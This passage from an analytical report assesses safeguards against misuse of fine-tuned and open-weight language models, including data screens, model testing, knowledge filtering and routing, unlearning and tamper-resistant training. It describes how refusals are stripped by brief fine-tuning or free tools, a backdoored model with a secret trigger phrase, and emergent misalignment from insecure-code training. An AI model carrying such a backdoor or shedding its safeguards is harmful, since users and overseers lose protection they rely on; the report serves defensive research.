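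*Antibody* (2026) combines hardening with changes to the customer's training run that reduce how much harmful examples affect the weights. It aims for the harder goal of doing this without making the model worse at the customer's legitimate task.

Such defences often fail if training continues. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on four open-weight models by training for three epochs on purely harmful data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

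These results are more worrying for open weights than for a fine-tuning API. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep training until the defence fails, while an API provider can cap the number of training steps and reject a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples. A defence that only slows the erosion might hold for as long as the provider allows training. Zloczower and colleagues' experiment doesn't show where to set that cap, and an attacker may be able to start a second job where the first one stopped.

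### Testing the trained model

Testing the finished model can reveal damage that no single training example shows. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how the company assesses each customised model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the customised model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level.

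Even a lenient threshold should stop a model that complies with nine out of ten harmful requests. Accidental erosion of safeguards is smaller and may be confined to subjects the test doesn't cover. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary data most consistently weakened protection against malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Microsoft's test uses the same four categories as its data screen, none of which is aimed at those subjects. OpenAI's category for illicit acts presumably covers at least malware and fraud.

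A test can also miss behaviour that it doesn't trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase, an arrangement known as a backdoor. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on ordinary requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% when the phrase was present. Testers who don't know the phrase have little chance of finding the backdoor.

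One training job can also produce several models. OpenAI saves usable copies from each of a job's last three epochs, and customers can train an already customised model again. A test result applies only to the weights the provider tested, so each copy and each new round of training needs its own test. Microsoft applies this rule to paused jobs by letting customers deploy the partly trained models only after a safety evaluation.

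Tests can also block honest customers. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer training a model to plan data analysis reported that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's evaluation now failed with the same settings. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence.

### Filtering, monitoring and withdrawal

Once the model is in use, the provider can apply the same classifiers as in a chat service. A classifier that runs as a separate model doesn't change when a customer trains the main one. But fine-tuning may alter the internal numbers that the linear probes described earlier rely on, so a provider would need to check that its probe still works on customised models.

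Classifiers and monitoring also give the provider a second chance to catch a backdoor, since the attacker has to send the secret phrase to the provider's servers to use the backdoor. In 2024 OpenAI said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customised models and monitored their use. Continuous testing lets the provider look for problems it didn't know about when the customer trained the model.

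If the provider finds misuse, it can withdraw the customised model. Microsoft states that customers can't download models they have fine-tuned for one of its hosted services, so no working copy remains elsewhere after it withdraws one. Providers also retire models routinely, which nobody can do to downloaded copies of Llama 2. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose refusals Qi and colleagues removed for less than 20 cents.

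### Honest customers and durable values

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the unintended loss of safeguards during fine-tuning as an accident risk, separate from misuse. The distinction is also useful for hosted models, because malicious and honest customers require different safeguards.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model as a study assistant for high-school students. The company passes every identity check, and its data contains nothing that a screen should block. If the training unintentionally weakens the model's refusals, a student may get harmful answers that the original model would have refused to give. Someone with bad intentions could exploit the same weakness with chat-only access.

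With fine-tuning APIs, durable values may be most useful for protecting honest customers. Their data may push against the model's values, but only incidentally, so values that withstand moderate pressure could survive. A malicious customer designs the data to overcome those values and can try again after a failure.

Training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate by 26.3 percentage points. Adding 500 safety examples removed 12.1 of those points, and fully durable values could have prevented the remaining 14.2. The model's ordinary refusals remained useful after training on Alpaca, since more than two-thirds of its answers scored below the maximum for harmfulness, compared with fewer than a tenth after training on 100 harmful examples.

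Safe behaviour beyond refusals also has to survive fine-tuning, because training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

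Few honest customers would assemble a dataset like that on purpose, but a company might have a lot of badly written code in its archives. Those archives would also contain plenty of sound code, which might weaken the effect. A safety test restricted to the customer's own subject could still miss this kind of change, and training that made only a fixed list of refusals durable could fail to prevent it. A developer would need to protect the model's general tendency to avoid harm.

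There are two reasons for caution about how much durable values would add. First, a provider can already mix in safety examples and test the finished model, and both should work better against accidents than against attackers, since honest customers aren't trying to get round them. Second, direct evidence is lacking. Zloczower and colleagues measured resistance to purely harmful data, and a defence that fails that test might still survive fine-tuning on a company's customer-service records. Developers who want to protect honest customers should measure durability against ordinary data as well.

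Honest developers also fine-tune open-weight models, often with no provider to test the result, so durable values might help each of them even more. The claim is therefore more convincing about who benefits than about which release mode benefits most. Within a fine-tuning API, honest customers have the most to gain.

### OpenAI's wind-down and the remaining market

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July from those that hadn't used a customised model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting them from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Existing customised models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

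Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's explanation from an email to developers. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

Other companies still offer fine-tuning, and Microsoft has the widest documented range. It lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, as well as open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b. In February 2026 it extended GPT-4o training for existing customers, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Customers can also fine-tune Microsoft's own MAI models, including by reinforcement learning on their own workflows, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft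 tops Google in image generation while playing catch-up on reasoning*. Microsoft has since introduced a licence that lets companies customise MAI models and run them in their own Azure cloud environment, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reports.

Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google still offered enterprise customers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and that Amazon offered the same for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

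Many of the models that customers can fine-tune through an API are well behind the strongest ones. OpenAI's own service supports supervised fine-tuning only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, all dating from April 2025. AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only a few months, so an attacker interested in hacking would probably do better with a downloaded model. The safeguards on these older hosted models therefore prevent little hacking, though they still protect honest customers and their users. If providers open their newest models to fine-tuning, the safeguards against malicious customers will matter much more.

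### Ranking the loads

The ranking of safeguards assumes that attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. For harms that a classifier covers, the classifier ranks first for both malicious and honest customers, because it keeps working after a customer's training has weakened the model's refusals. For other harms, the ranking depends on the type of customer.

The table ranks data moderation and tests of the trained model together, because either can stop an attack that uses blatantly harmful examples.

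| Safeguard | Load against malicious customers | Load for honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Data moderation and tests of the trained model, together | Highest | Second, almost entirely from the tests |
| Checks on who may train, with monitoring and withdrawal | Second | Low |
| Limits on the training, including added safety examples | Third | Third |
| Trained refusals and durable values | Low, and close to zero for ordinary refusals | Highest |

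The evidence is strongest for ranking ordinary refusals low against malicious customers, since ten examples were enough to remove most of them. The top two places in that column are less certain because a skilled attacker may get past both the screen and the tests, as Qi and colleagues did with separate attacks in 2023. Only account checks and monitoring would then remain to keep that attacker from getting a working model. In the column for honest customers, refusals rank first because so many survived ordinary training, but that result comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and the share that survives may differ in current models.

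## Knowledge removal: the safeguard that depends least on who holds the weights

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals, which gave users access to harmful knowledge the model already had. If it had lacked that knowledge, the same training would have made it compliant but not very useful to an attacker, which is the outcome knowledge removal aims for. This safeguard needs no provider between the user and the model, so it can still work after a developer publishes the weights, as long as the knowledge is hard to restore.

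How hard that is depends largely on whether the developer acts before, during or after training.

### Filtering, routing and unlearning

To filter pretraining data, a developer scores each document for hazardous content, discards those above a chosen threshold and trains the model on the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, token filtering slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute.

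Routing keeps the hazardous text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. When training reaches a document labelled hazardous, it updates mainly or only the weights in that part. After training, the developer can delete that part, or keep it in a version for trusted users.

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. A common method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the model further to minimise a quantity that Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write in essence as

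*L* = (mean over hazardous text of ‖*φ*(*t*) − *cu*‖²) + *α* × (mean over other text of ‖*φ*(*t*) − *φ*₀(*t*)‖²)

Here *φ*(*t*) is the set of numbers the model computes for token *t* at a chosen layer, and *φ*₀(*t*) is the same set before unlearning. *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* sets how far to push *φ*(*t*) along it, and *α* sets the weight of the second term. The first term scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, while the second preserves its processing of other text.

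A model can satisfy this formula without losing the knowledge. The weights that store it may barely change, as long as the later layers can no longer use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, so a little more training can bring hidden ones back. A well-filtered model has much less to bring back, because all it knows of the subject is what the filter missed or what it inferred from permitted text. Deleting a routed part removes the weights that store the knowledge. In both cases, an attacker therefore has to teach the model the subject.

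Casper and colleagues reviewed independent attempts to reverse unlearning and similar defences. Developers of methods designed to resist tampering had often reported resistance to thousands of examples, but even these methods failed within several hundred training steps, and often within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### Filtering in Deep Ignorance

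O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filter targeted biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It first searched each document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 91% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then assessed the rest, using about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

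The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Much of that text was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' method was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues still found no loss of unrelated abilities. On hazardous biology questions asked without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

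The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 biology documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, and the team judged them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best existing defences added after training.

Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own work could therefore remove an unlearning safeguard by accident, while a filtered model should keep its protection.

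O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. Their main results are also limited because none of the models had been trained to follow instructions, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

### How fast filtered models relearn

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) got a much less reassuring result in *DETER*. They filtered medical text out of the training data for models with up to about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. They counted the fine-tuning tokens each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million, about the length of a novel. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this to 0.15 million.

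Shilov and colleagues used a similar measure but got a very different figure. Their model, trained on Wikipedia with biology filtered out, needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up, depending on how strict the filter was. The upper figure is about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training data.

The most likely explanation is that medical papers differ from most web pages in format and phrasing, so a model can get much better at predicting them before it learns much medicine. Wikipedia's biology articles are written like its other articles, so the model had to learn more of their content. If that's right, Glarou and Jaggi's figure understates how long it takes to relearn a subject. It still shows that a claim about resistance means little unless we know how resistance was measured.

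Glarou and Jaggi mainly aimed to improve on filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the discarded medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of training to relearn the removed knowledge, up from 0.10 million with filtering alone. Such training often damages a finished model, but here it had little effect on general performance, although biology suffered somewhat. The method's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which had slightly different settings.

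### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues' main contribution is a routing method called selective gradient masking. Training calculates a set of adjustments to the weights, called a gradient, and masking sets some of those adjustments to zero. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, and 64 of 4,096 other units in each block of layers.

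The rule depends on a document's label. For text labelled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part learns from it. For text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to predict without it. For unlabelled text, the whole network learns as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Hazardous documents in unlabelled text can change any weight, but once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter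 that missed the same text would have let all of it into training.

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters. After deletion, it needed 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, the same as a strictly filtered model, whereas a model treated with RMU needed 50. Routing made training on general subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient. Both test models were tiny by current standards, and Spanish and encyclopaedia biology are easier to label than weapons research.

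### GRAM: separate modules for four subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several subjects at once. The company AE Studio developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

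*h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the general-purpose core and the other *E*ᵢ are the modules. Each *m*ᵢ is 1 if *E*ᵢ is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so *m*₁ is always 1.

When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the text, and the core learns from it with a probability that the developer sets. In the main experiment the probability was 0.5, so the core learned from about half of the hazardous batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen at this stage. A higher probability makes the complete model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge behind after the module is deleted.

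The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject. They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.5 means the model predicted text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. A good result is close to 1 on general text and much lower on a removed subject.

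GRAM closely matched separately filtered models on both counts. It needed one training run, and turning its four modules on or off gives 16 possible versions, whereas filtering needed five runs to produce five versions. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects against 0.85 (lower is better). A simpler alternative, which trains small add-ons for a filtered model, did about as well as GRAM in the main test but worse when labels were missing or several add-ons were active at once.

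Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. However, Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. A developer therefore can't assume that removal will keep a model below a fixed level of danger as it grows.

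In the relearning test, GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while the effect of an unlearning method was mostly reversed. The attack used about 0.5 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many as in Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect more training to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

The GRAM researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They measured text prediction and did not test practical tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is "not sure it ever will be."

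### Removable experts in finished models

Routing during pretraining can't help with a model that already exists. Jin and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts after pretraining, in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router used much more for hazardous text than for general text.

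They then trained the new experts on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, and trained the router to send each kind of text to the matching group. Deleting the new experts left a good deal of hazardous knowledge in the model, so they used RMU to suppress the rest. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. "Fine-tuned" means given 250 million tokens of ordinary training, with life-science material removed from the data.

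| Model | Original | Experts deleted, then RMU | Fine-tuned before a final deletion | Fine-tuned after deletion | RMU alone, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the rise in Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 42.8%. They got that result by putting the hazardous experts back, fine-tuning the whole model and then deleting the experts again, which only a developer who still has the experts can do. Someone who downloads the public version can only fine-tune what is left, which raised the score to 63.0%.

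That result is still better than RMU alone, but it is far from complete removal. The fine-tuning also used only harmless data, whereas an attacker would train on biology. Before fine-tuning, deleting the experts without RMU had lowered Qwen3.5's score only to 62.9%, so the lowest scores depended on unlearning, and fine-tuning reversed most of the further reduction that unlearning had produced. For a developer with a finished model, this method improves on unlearning alone but is a poor substitute for filtering the data before training.

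### Missing knowledge and missing propensities

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering an entire scientific or technical domain out of the training data can create a durable safeguard, but that filtering for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not. Filtering out narrow scientific topics has also had poor results, and one attempt at filtering, in OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective.

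O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a propensity, unlike a laboratory procedure, doesn't depend on precise information. A model trained only on polite text still learns vocabulary and grammar, and a few examples can teach it to use them for insults. The facts needed for a laboratory procedure come from a small share of the training documents, and if those documents are missing, examples of compliance can't supply the facts.

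Maini et al. and Li et al. filtered toxic or harmful text out of the training data and then gave their models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models with the same safety training, perhaps because a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like before it can learn to avoid it. O'Brien et al. tested Maini et al.'s models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

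This is direct evidence that tampering affects missing knowledge and trained dispositions differently. Developers used filtering in both cases, but its effect lasted only when the target was technical knowledge. The models and attacks differed, so this was not a controlled comparison, and O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Still, the gap is very large, since ten examples can remove refusals while 10,000 training steps leave much of a filter's effect in place.

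Knowledge removal offers little protection against harassment, simple scams or hateful propaganda, because a model needs no rare facts to produce them. Developers who report filtering their training data may also have removed something other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing personal data and sexual content from a language model's training text and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

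### When the attacker supplies the text

An attacker can also put missing knowledge into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking blocked this at first, but an attack that used both fine-tuning and the summary defeated all the defences, alone or combined.

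How much this helps an attacker is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could read it themselves. This is a fair point when a single paper contains the answer, as in their test, but a real project would require finding many papers, judging which are reliable and fitting them together. A model might help a lot with that. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical information better than non-experts do, so a model without the background knowledge might also search badly, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

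Search tools could considerably reduce the protective load of knowledge removal if they let attackers make up for the missing knowledge. In the earlier invented example for open weights, knowledge removal had a miss rate of 0.3 and a load of 0.63. If half of all attackers could make up for the missing knowledge this way, the miss rate would rise to 0.65 and the load would fall to 0.315, which is still about ten times the load of refusals.

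### Relearning by well-funded groups

Computing costs won't stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Good training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues took the biology documents for their attack from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This could stop an individual, but a government weapons programme has both money and experts. Much of the text that filters discard is public, so a patient group could collect it again and train on far more than 305 million tokens.

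With open weights, a group that restores the removed knowledge can upload the new model, and other attackers can download it without repeating the work. People already share models whose refusals have been removed. A secretive government programme probably wouldn't publish its version, but a hobbyist might, so relearning has to be hard enough to deter people who would do it for fun.

### Offensive security and other shared skills

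Some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A programmer who can find flaws to fix can usually find flaws to exploit. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open problem for filtering, and Anthropic warns that there may be no way to separate some capabilities cleanly.

For hacking, the evidence shows only that developers can remove factual knowledge about attacks. Jin and colleagues deleted experts from Qwen3.5 and applied RMU, which lowered its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.2% and its general knowledge score by less than two points. But a model can fail questions about attack techniques and still be good at reading code. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while most of the programming data went to the core. Neither experiment tested whether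 the model could still break into a computer.

Biology may be easier to separate, but legitimate users still lose something. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology from Intern-S2, its score on ten related biology and health subjects fell to 68.2%, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. The two versions scored within a point of each other on all other subjects. Across the three models, scores on the general benchmark that includes these subjects fell by four to six points. The ten subjects make up 15% of the benchmark's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline, so students, doctors and biologists would lose the most.

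Casper and colleagues' point about narrow topics makes this worse. If only broad filtering lasts, a developer can't remove a few dangerous procedures and keep most of virology. The developer has to remove enough of the surrounding subject that attackers can't easily fill the gap, and vaccine researchers use that material too.

### The value of removal in each release mode

Users of a chat service can't train the model, so they can't exploit the main weakness of unlearning. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models only through prompts, circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well. A provider that wants a second safeguard in case its classifiers fail could therefore use unlearning at much lower cost than training a new model on filtered data. Filtering would still be safer if someone stole the weights.

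Tiered access is also an alternative to removal here, since a provider can already unblock a subject for verified specialists. Anthropic's own service gives verified biologists extra help with biology but not with hacking, so it no longer fits Roland and colleagues' argument that tiered access forces a choice between every capability and a weaker model overall. The better argument for GRAM is that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge from a module that is turned off. The provider would still decide who gets the module, so GRAM would supplement identity checks without replacing them.

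Filtered models could also serve specialists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a restricted database of hazardous knowledge. Filtered models can use facts supplied in their prompts. This is a weakness with open weights, but it would be useful here because the provider controls the database.

On a fine-tuning API, a customer can try to train the knowledge back in, but the provider sees the data. Hundreds of millions of tokens of virology would be easy to notice, even if a screen found nothing harmful in any single document. A few hundred thousand tokens would be much harder to notice, so the disagreement over how fast models relearn matters to providers. Reinforcement fine-tuning should help the customer less, because it mainly rewards answers the model can already produce.

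Knowledge removal is most valuable with open weights, where nobody can require classifiers, monitor use or limit training. For technical subjects that are reasonably separate from everyday skills, filtering data before training has the best evidence, and routing might achieve the same with less waste if it works in much larger models. Routing would also let a developer publish the model without its hazardous modules and host the complete version for verified users. Vaccine researchers could then still use the knowledge, though they couldn't download it.

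## Trained refusals and durable values in open weights

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish its weights. Sceptics doubt that this training stops anyone who sets out to do harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. No access-level safeguard binds a person who runs the weights.
2. Refusals are cheap to remove.
3. Once one person has removed them, everyone else can use the result.
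4. The hazardous knowledge is still in the model afterwards.

If all four are true, trained refusals do little to prevent deliberate misuse, and neither do broader values unless they are much harder to remove. The argument doesn't cover people who don't want to misuse a model, and values could still prevent a good deal of harm when those people use it.

### Safeguards the user has to install

Anyone who runs a model privately can leave out its filters, but some developers publish filters anyway. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims Shieldstral matches models seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A school that runs an open-weight model for its pupils might well install it.

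Some technical proposals would restrict how people can use a released model. Hardware locking would let a model run only on particular secure machines. A developer could also publish an encrypted model and keep the sole ability to encrypt prompts for it, so that every prompt had to pass through the developer. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 10,000 times as many. Both proposals would also change the release mode, because users could no longer run the full model independently. The sceptics are therefore right about access-level safeguards for open weights in the ordinary sense.

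### Ten minutes without special hardware

Removing refusals used to take some expertise, but in May 2026 Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove them from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The FT's article, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, also reports that the tool's creator claimed to have done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. When the FT and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered models, an altered Gemma 3 answered a question about attacking people with a toxic gas and wrote code to steal credit card details.

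Most users don't need to spend the ten minutes, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report, found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face with refusals removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later counted more than 8,000. The tool's creator told the FT that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that users had downloaded such models 13 million times. Those last two figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads.

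How people use these models is much harder to find out. According to WXXI News, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Other people use altered models to make pornography, and some security researchers have legitimate uses for them. These anecdotes show that criminals are interested in these models, but not that the models helped them.

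Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested more systematically whether any model's refusals withstand tampering. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. For every pair they looked for the settings that gave the highest

*H*(*a*(*θ*)), subject to *U*(*a*(*θ*)) ≥ 0.9 × *U*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the original model and *a*(*θ*) is the model after the attack. *H* is a score from 0 to 1 from an automated grader, which rates how compliant, specific and convincing the model's answers to harmful requests are. *U* is accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The condition excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. Without it, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%.

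Even with this condition, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on every model. The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, but two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were just as vulnerable in a smaller test. Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference. Some Qwen3 models resisted the attacks slightly better than versions without the later stages of training, while Llama 3 models resisted them slightly less well, apparently because they had learned to write better answers.

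The grader scores whether an answer looks useful but can't assess whether the instructions would work, so the scores are limited evidence of danger. However, the sceptics' premise is only that refusals are cheap to remove, and the evidence for that is very strong.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If ordinary refusals are so fragile, a developer could try to train tougher ones. An influential attempt from 2024, called TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates attacks during training. The developer repeatedly lets a simulated attacker fine-tune the model, checks how well the safeguard has survived, and adjusts the original weights so that it survives better next time. In essence, training looks for weights *θ* that minimise

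*λ* × E[*L*ₛₐₑ(*a*(*θ*))] + *L*ₖₑₑₚ(*θ*)

where *L*ₛₐₑ measures how badly the safeguard has failed after attack *a*, and E averages this over the simulated attacks. *L*ₖₑₑₚ measures the loss of ordinary abilities, and *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. The hope is to make an attacker spend far more time and money, even if nobody can make removal impossible.

The formula also suggests why this is difficult. Training lowers the average damage from the attacks the developer simulated, but a real attacker can choose any attack and needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues note that developers of such methods have each trained against a narrow class of attacks.

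Early results overstated how durable these defences were. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several of them, including TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and concluded that even evaluating them is exceedingly difficult and can easily mislead. According to Dombrowski and colleagues' summary of that work, small differences in an attacker's training settings were enough to remove supposedly resistant safeguards.

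Testing tends to make a defence look more durable than it is, because developers can't try every possible attack. If 20 attacks fail, a 21st, or one of the 20 with a different learning rate, may still succeed. Qi, Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers confine their claims to well-defined threats. For instance, a developer could report that a safeguard survived 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on a stated dataset, without calling the model tamper-resistant in general.

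Tests that use only fine-tuning also miss other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, tested three open-weight models against cheaper attacks that involve no training. One model had safety built into its pretraining, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard. Harmful responses rose substantially, even though the safeguards were meant to make the models more robust to harmful fine-tuning.

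Hossain and colleagues found only small gains from TAR. In one published model, it lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but accuracy on the general test dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

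Some defences did much better when Hossain and colleagues restricted the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned to that attack, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, although the gain on a Llama model was much smaller. At full strength, the same kind of attack produced harmfulness scores of at least 0.82 against every version they tried. Only the provider of a fine-tuning API can enforce limits on training steps and data, so tamper-resistant training may be more useful for hosted models than for the open-weight models it was designed to protect.

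Developers have published little evidence about their own models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Sharing the cost of removal

Imagine that a future defence does work, and that removing the refusals from a model costs $100,000. This would deter nearly every individual. But if one group pays for the removal and uploads the result, and 10,000 people use it, the cost comes to $10 each. More generally, each user of the shared copy faces a cost of

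*C*/*N* + *r*

where *C* is the cost of removal, *N* is the number of users and *r* is what it costs one of them to run the model. The safeguard affects only the first term. Raising *C* tenfold, which would be a remarkable research achievement, would raise the cost per user from $10 to $100. In practice the group might not even ask for the money, in which case the others would pay nothing for removal.

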